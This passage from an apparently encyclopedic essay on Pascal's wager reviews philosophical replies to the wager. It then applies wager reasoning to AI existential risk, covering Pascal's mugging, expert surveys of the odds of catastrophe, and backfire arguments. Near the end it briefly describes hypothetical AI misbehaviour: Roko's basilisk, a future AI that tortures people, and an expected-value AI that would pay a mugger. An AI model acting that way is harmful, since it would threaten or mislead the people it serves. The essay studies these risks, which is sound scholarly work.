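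This supports striking out rows, as Morris's filter does. It also somewhat weakens Saka's charge of ethnocentrism, since Lebens gives people of every tradition the same permission. But loyalty is not evidence, so it can excuse a Jew from considering Islam without making Islam any less likely, and it cannot rule out a god who rewards unbelievers. The permission also covers secular people for whom any religious observance is unthinkable, and Lebens does not address his wager to them.

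### Whether belief improves the odds

Golding asks what justifies the assumption that believing in God makes salvation more likely at all. Duncan turns this question into a precise condition. Let pc be the probability of the Christian-favoring god, ps that of the skeptic-favoring god, H the value of salvation, and f the worldly advantage that a person expects from not being a Christian. Christianity then has the higher expected utility exactly when

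pc − ps > f/H

If f is 10 and H is 1,000,000, pc must exceed ps by more than 0.00001. As H grows, f/H shrinks toward zero, so for practical purposes the condition becomes pc > ps. An all-accepting god would add the same amount to both sides, so it would not affect the condition.

The illustrative table assumes that pc is 300 times ps. Duncan denies that anyone in the wagerer's position can know that pc is greater than ps at all. He grants that the Christian-favoring god has scripture on its side, but considers this extremely weak evidence, because the Gospels contradict one another and were written decades after the events by people who were not eyewitnesses. He then argues that a morally perfect god would not refuse anyone salvation over an innocent belief. Quinn had replied to a similar complaint that no finite being deserves an infinite reward, so God wrongs nobody by withholding it. Duncan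 compares such a god to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. None of the children had earned candy, but the teacher has still treated that child unfairly.

This argument counts against both gods, and Duncan thinks it reduces the probability of each to a small fraction of 1 percent. But he finds the god who favors skeptics slightly less objectionable. If the evidence for God is insufficient, people who decline to believe are following the evidence, and a god who rewards them is at least rewarding a virtue. This offsets the advantage from scripture. Since nobody can estimate such small probabilities precisely enough to tell which is greater, he concludes that the wager supports neither belief nor unbelief.

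The last step is the weakest. We often know which of two tiny probabilities is greater without being able to measure either one. A person can be sure that lightning is more likely to kill her than a meteorite, even if her estimate of each chance is off by a factor of ten. And if salvation is as valuable as Duncan supposes, a tiny difference in probability is enough. He therefore needs the moral argument to roughly cancel the evidence from scripture, which it might do if that evidence is as weak as he says. Someone who finds the case for Christianity about as strong as the case against it will not agree that the evidence is that weak.

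Duncan could still ask why a perfect god would leave the evidence balanced and then make salvation depend on belief. Morris's claim that evidence comes with practice would answer this, but only if practice reveals real evidence and not just an impression of it.

### Who can use the wager

Pasternack objects on more practical grounds to filters drawn from religious tradition. Believers may find them reasonable, but the wager is meant to persuade nonbelievers, who have no reason to trust the tradition. He looks instead for constraints within the wager itself. A trickster god like Loki, for instance, offers no stable reward to enter in a decision table. If a god cared above all about purple slippers, our sense of value would be badly wrong, and a wagerer who accepted this could no longer trust her judgment of what is worth winning.

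To deal with gods whose demands are merely petty, Pasternack relies on Kant's view that practical reason must presuppose a just universe. An unbeliever who doubts tradition may well doubt that view too. Several of Pasternack's constraints also share the fault that Golding found in Morris's argument. For example, Pasternack is right that there is no point in betting *on* a god who saves everyone, but that god would still save the atheist.

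Morris can answer Pasternack by admitting that the wager is not for every unbeliever. In *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Oppy says that atheists and agnostics typically see hardly any more reason to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternatives. For them, weighting the gods by plausibility will not favor Christianity by much, if at all. Morris's argument is meant for someone who already finds Christianity far more credible than its rivals.

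Feser (2025), in *Mackie on Pascal's Wager*, limits the wager's use in much the same way. He agrees with Mackie that the wager is useless to a person for whom no religion is a live option, since it gives her no way to choose among them. For someone who finds the arguments for Christianity strong but still has doubts, he treats it as only a final push toward belief. Christianity teaches that original sin has damaged human reason, so she suspects that this damage is causing her doubts. Feser compares her to the mathematician John Nash in the film *A Beautiful Mind*, who learns to ignore hallucinations that he has good reason to distrust.

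Rival gods are not much of a problem for Feser's wagerer, because she has already judged Christianity very plausible. The comparison with Nash is less convincing, because the wagerer is using a doctrine she is unsure of to discount her doubts about that doctrine. Any religion that taught that human reason is corrupt could also give its inquirers the same advice.

In *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, Rota (2016) argues that a serious commitment to living a Christian life is rational for anyone who can rationally give Christianity a probability of at least one half. At that level, no incompatible religion can be more probable than Christianity. Morris's parity about God does not guarantee this, because the probability of theism may be divided among several gods, as it is in the table. His wagerer can still have a good bet if Christianity's probability is below one half, but she has to compare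 it with its rivals.

Franklin shows what this comparison might look like for an educated Westerner today. In his sample table, materialist atheism has a probability of 0.7, the sect of the person's parents 0.1, a vague spirituality 0.1, the Hindu school Advaita Vedanta 0.01 and Mormonism 0.005. Some of the payoffs are unknown until the person investigates. Franklin compares the problem to that of an animal deciding whether to commit to one feeding ground or explore further. When a little more information is easy to get and could change the probabilities a great deal, exploring is the better choice. So the wager he recommends is to study the religions that look most promising, talk with their believers and perhaps pray, before committing to any of them.

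## Wager-style arguments for giving AI risk priority

Whether a huge prize can make up for a small probability also matters outside religion. Some people argue that preventing an AI catastrophe should be one of society's top priorities, partly because it could kill everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that this reasoning can turn into Pascal's wager. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it would also prevent every future life, preventing it should always come first, however unlikely it is. They think this idea has "a powerful hold" on people who work on AI safety.

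Narayanan and Kapoor also object when the argument counts only the billions of people who could die in a catastrophe. Even a 1 percent risk would then seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but they say nobody has a sound method for arriving at the 1 percent. This objection does not depend on the probability being tiny, since 1 percent is not, and it would apply even if the stakes were modest.

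### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the worry about tiny probabilities its best-known form in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. The stranger's number is far larger, yet it takes only a few symbols to write.

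Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer to describe. Adding an arrow makes the threat only slightly longer to describe but vastly increases the number of victims, so the AI would pay. Yudkowsky thought paying was absurd, but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain where the reasoning goes wrong.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal says that he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers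 are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger's assurance is a problem for attempts to repair the wager just by making the prize finite. A finite prize lets a wagerer rank gods by plausibility, but if there is no limit on its size, it can still make up for any probability above zero. The mugging is in effect a secular form of the epistemically unconcerned wager, which is supposed to work however improbable God is.

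### The reply that the risk is not tiny

In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complained that people dismiss any gamble with a big payoff as another Pascal's wager. His example was cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later. He argued that the wager fails because its probability is tiny and because equally improbable gods offer opposite payoffs for the same action, not because its payoff is large. A large payoff doesn't show that a gamble has either fault.

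*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* applies this to AI. Its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, and they gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but worth acting on because of all the future people at stake. The author says a 10 percent chance is an ordinary probability that people reason about all the time.

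This reply has the same structure as Morris's epistemically concerned wager, though writers on AI risk do not seem to have drawn on Morris. Both replies give up the claim that the argument works at any odds and are aimed at someone who already finds the hypothesis fairly credible. Morris's wagerer starts near even odds, and most estimates of AI catastrophe are well below that, but a bet can still be worthwhile at lower odds. In the earlier example of a bet that costs 10 units and can yield 1,000, the expected gain at 5 percent would still be 40 units.

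### What experts estimate

Some of the newest estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median answers were:

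| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on an earlier survey of the same panel, lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about a worse outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends the result in its *FAQ* by noting that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5 percent for most and 10 percent for one.

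Other surveys have found higher probabilities for lesser disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a catastrophe in that survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses (University of Queensland, 2026), so these answers provide little evidence about extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology asked national-security professionals about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people. Forty percent of them gave it a chance of 5 percent or more, so the median estimate was below 5 percent.

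Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should base policy on such figures. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Forecasters have no comparable data for extinction by AI, so they are guessing, and their guesses differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other events.

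A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every remote danger for a whole career without anyone finding out.

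Surveys of researchers also have problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's point of view. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 to name their single greatest worry about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk. This is consistent with a median of 5 percent, since a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about misinformation, but it suggests that few researchers treat the 5 percent as a reason to put extinction first.

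These criticisms show that the estimates are unreliable, but not that the true risk is tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would mean about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is better. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard. But this argument concerns governments, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. Like Morris's wagerer, a person deciding what to do with her career can act on her own judgment of the odds.

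### One person's chance of making a difference

Showing that the risk of catastrophe is substantial does not fully answer the charge of Pascalian reasoning. Suppose that a hurricane has an even chance of hitting a city, and a stranger offers to turn it away by magic for five dollars. It would be foolish to pay him despite the danger, because the chance that the payment makes a difference is almost zero.

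Now suppose that the risk of AI killing everyone is 5 percent, and that one person's work lowers it by one in a billion, to 4.9999999 percent. With 8 billion lives at stake, the expected benefit is

0.000000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 lives

The 5 percent does not appear in this calculation. The answer would be the same if the risk were 1 percent or 50 percent, as long as the work lowered it by the same amount. (If the work instead removed one billionth *of the existing risk*, the 5 percent would count, and the expected benefit would be 0.4 lives.)

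Saving eight lives in expectation is a lot for one career, but the person will almost certainly save nobody, which is why some people still call the choice Pascalian. The charge is stronger if future generations count. If extinction would also prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, the same work would save 10 million lives in expectation. Even if its chance of success fell to one in 10 quadrillion, the odds that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger, it would still save one life in expectation. Balfour constructs a similar mugging in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

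Others compare work on AI risk to voting or safety engineering. One aircraft inspector will probably never prevent a crash, but thousands of inspectors together prevent some. Likewise, if a million people each lowered the risk from AI by one in a billion, they would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point in total and save 8 million lives in expectation. A million payments to Bostrom's mugger would not add up like this, because whether he has magic powers doesn't depend on how many people pay him.

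This is a good way to tell the cases apart, but it works only if the million people would lower the risk. Airlines have crash records to show that inspections help, while for AI there is mostly expert opinion. The University of Queensland reports that the experts in the 272-person study expected 5 of the 24 kinds of risk to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe with pragmatic precautions, instead of 18. That is encouraging, but it rests on the same sort of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

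### Backfire, delay and other catastrophes

Efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe might also cause one, just as betting on one god might anger another. Derek Leben sets out a version of this problem in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). He counts only catastrophes that pass a plausibility threshold. A lawsuit once claimed that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben thinks this may fall below the threshold, while destruction by AI passes it. But he thinks it is also plausible enough that humanity could die out because it did not build a superintelligent AI that could have saved it. If both losses are infinite, he says, they cancel out, and the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter in favor of building it.

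Leben's threshold is too crude for this job. Once two catastrophes pass it, he treats them as equal, even if one is fifty times as likely as the other. With finite stakes they need not cancel. Let a be the probability that building AI destroys humanity, b the probability that humanity dies out for lack of AI, L the loss in either case, and g the ordinary benefits of AI. Building it is then the better choice only if

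a − b < g/L

This has the same form as Duncan's condition for betting on Christianity. If a is 5 percent, b is 1 percent and L is 8 billion lives, the ordinary benefits would have to outweigh 320 million expected deaths. Leben also compares building AI with never building it, and leaves out delay. He takes his second catastrophe from an Isaac Asimov story about whether humanity can survive the heat death of the universe, and waiting twenty years would hardly affect that danger. People would die during the delay of diseases that AI might have cured, but this loss is finite and one can try to estimate it.

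The possibility that the work backfires is harder to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, though they leave the argument for a later essay. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can estimate this risk, but restrictions could still increase it. If one person's work has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 0.9-in-a-billion chance of causing it, the expected benefit falls from 8 lives to 0.8. If the chance of causing it is 1.1 in a billion, the result is an expected loss of 0.8 lives. She can't measure chances this small, so she needs some other reason to think her work is more likely to help than to harm.

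A plausibility filter works well against invented threats. A 2026 book review in The New Republic describes Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that tortures everyone who failed to help create it. An AI that tortures everyone who did help is just as easy to imagine, and there is no evidence for either. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that such finite threats would not cancel exactly, so an AI that only multiplied probabilities by stakes might still base its decisions on the tiny difference left over. A person who gives such threats little weight and also limits how much any outcome can count avoids this problem.

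But the filter can't remove backfire, because serious people believe in it and can explain how it would happen. In this respect, backfire is more like the established religions that Saka wanted in Pascal's table than like the skeptic-favoring god. It is at least easier to investigate than a god. For example, researchers can look at whether past restrictions on a technology moved it to less careful developers. One project may also turn out to be much safer than another.

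Other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, compete for the same money and effort. The Forecasting Research Institute computed the share of each expert's estimated total risk of global catastrophe this century that came from AI. The median share was about two-thirds if AI progress is rapid and about 30 percent if it is slow. These shares don't show where an extra dollar would do the most good, since a smaller risk may be cheaper to reduce. But a society can divide its money between AI and pandemics, whereas few religions would accept a partial conversion.

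### Acting without believing

Clifford's objection has less force against wager-style arguments about AI risk, because he allowed people to act on probabilities. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent thinks it probably won't happen, and she can work to prevent it without changing her mind, whereas Pascal's unbeliever was supposed to end up believing in God.

Something like Garber's worry about the convert remains, because a person who spends years in the AI safety community may come to think the risk is higher without learning anything new about it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe that community as an echo chamber where a high estimate of the risk has become a sign of commitment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject already had a median estimate of about 50 percent, ten times that of the surveyed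 researchers. The paper attributed this partly to who chose to attend.

She can check her views against evidence that people outside the community also have, which Morris's convert may not be able to do. The panel's forecasts for 2100 were five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so seeing how fast AI improves should change her estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence has much effect on people's views of extinction, and note that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds. They have more hope for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, where forecasters can find out whether they were right.
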